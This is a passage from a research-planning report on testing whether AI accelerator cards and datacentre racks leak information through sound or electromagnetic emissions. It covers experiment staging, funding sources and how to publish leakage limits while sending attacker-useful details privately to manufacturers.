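A microphone's wiring can also pick up radio signals and magnetic fields. Half of the recordings should therefore come from an identical microphone whose opening is sealed against sound. If the job can still be identified from the sealed microphone's recordings, the signal isn't acoustic. Arefin and Serwadda's experiment with a consumer graphics card has no such check, so it is hard to know how much of their result came from sound.

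If the open microphone does no better than guessing at 10 cm in a quiet chamber, there is no need to test coil whine in a data hall. Fan noise still needs to be tested there, because it depends on the whole rack's cooling system. Sensors on the rack's frame and coolant pipes are more promising for the hall than a microphone in the aisle. Running randomly scheduled jobs for a few days would show whether the sensors pick up anything useful.

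### What a university could do, and what needs an operator

A university with a screened chamber could complete the single-card stage in three to six months, including the sound tests and measurements of the current in the card's power cable. It would need several cards of the same model so that some could be kept out of the training data. These experiments would show whether a datacentre GPU radiates like a consumer one, which is the biggest open question about the hardware.

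Researchers without access to the real equipment can sometimes imitate it. In *Pre-Characterization of Electromagnetic Side-Channel Leakage Using Publicly Available Information*, Teodoro, Vieira and Queiroz (2026) emulated a Brazilian voting machine using an ordinary VGA monitor and information published by the electoral authority. A university could copy a rack's workload in the same way, but it could not reproduce the rack's leakage, which depends on the exact layout of boards, cables and covers.

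The rack stages need an owner who can spare the machine. A $4 million rack used over four years costs about $83,000 a month, plus electricity. A national laboratory that runs its own accelerators may be the best host, since it can clear a rack of other work and doesn't compete with AI companies. The hall and substation tests need a commercial operator if the results are to apply to a large training cluster. The operator also has the records needed for scoring. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) reports that the small management processor on each server already collects temperature, power draw and fan speed.

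The secrecy of government emission limits mainly makes it hard to judge whether a result is good enough. A university can publish its measurements in ordinary units, such as field strength at a stated distance and bandwidth, and a national authority can privately compare them with its own limits. A government laboratory that compares the results with secret limits may be unable to publish anything, so the partners in a joint study should agree before they start which measurements will stay public.

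A brief search found no public call or budget for measuring the emissions of accelerator racks. The nearest plans from 2025 and 2026 cover parts of the work:

- Nevo proposes that CISA or CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, should maintain testbeds for side-channel analysis of AI hardware. He also wants the US defence or energy department to build small pilot facilities for inference, and the government to help industry adopt its emission-control technology. These are recommendations without a budget.
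- NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* workshop in July 2026 brought together NIST, CAISI and the defence department's high-performance computing programme. The agenda from NIST (2026) lists a talk by Luis Cosio of the SL5 Task Force on "AI705", a set of additions to ICD 705 that covers emanation protection for frontier AI datacentres.
- HMGCC Co-Creation's *Development of advanced electromagnetic sensors*, a 2025 call from a UK national security partnership, offered up to £250,000 for a 16-week project. It sought prototype sensors that cover at least 1 MHz to 4 GHz, named TEMPEST as a reason and required no security clearance.
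- The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Research topics 2026*, a list for UK intelligence fellowships, includes quantum magnetometers for very slow magnetic fields, which might suit measurements outside a shielded hall.

Funding on the scale of the British call would probably pay for the single-card stage. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, finds that datacentre standards rarely recommend sufficient emanation controls outside classified settings. The single-card stage should be done soon, because the people who write the next versions of those standards will have to choose shielding levels with or without measurements.

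### Publishing limits without publishing an attack

The team can publish in full what a defender needs to know, which is how strong the leakage is, how far it travels and how much shielding would stop it. It can report the strongest leakage in each broad frequency band, with the detection limits and the number of traces. An attacker would also want the exact frequencies, the best probe positions, the software that aligns the traces and a trained classifier, so the team can send these privately to the manufacturer and the operator.

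Alhalawani and colleagues plan to release their code, trained models and sample traces. This is reasonable for a Raspberry Pi, which anyone can buy and record. Recordings from a production rack are much harder to get, so releasing them could save an attacker the most difficult part of the preparation.

Withholding details makes the results harder to check, which matters more if the operator paid for the work and would prefer a reassuring answer. A second laboratory should therefore receive all the details and repeat the main tests. Any agreement with the operator should let it remove details that would help an attacker, but not let it block publication of an unwelcome result.

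A published limit should include enough information for readers to recalculate it for an attacker who collects more traces. For example, a laboratory that found nothing above −140 dBm in 2 million traces has not ruled out a leak at −150 dBm, which an attacker could detect with 20 million traces if random noise is what limits detection.
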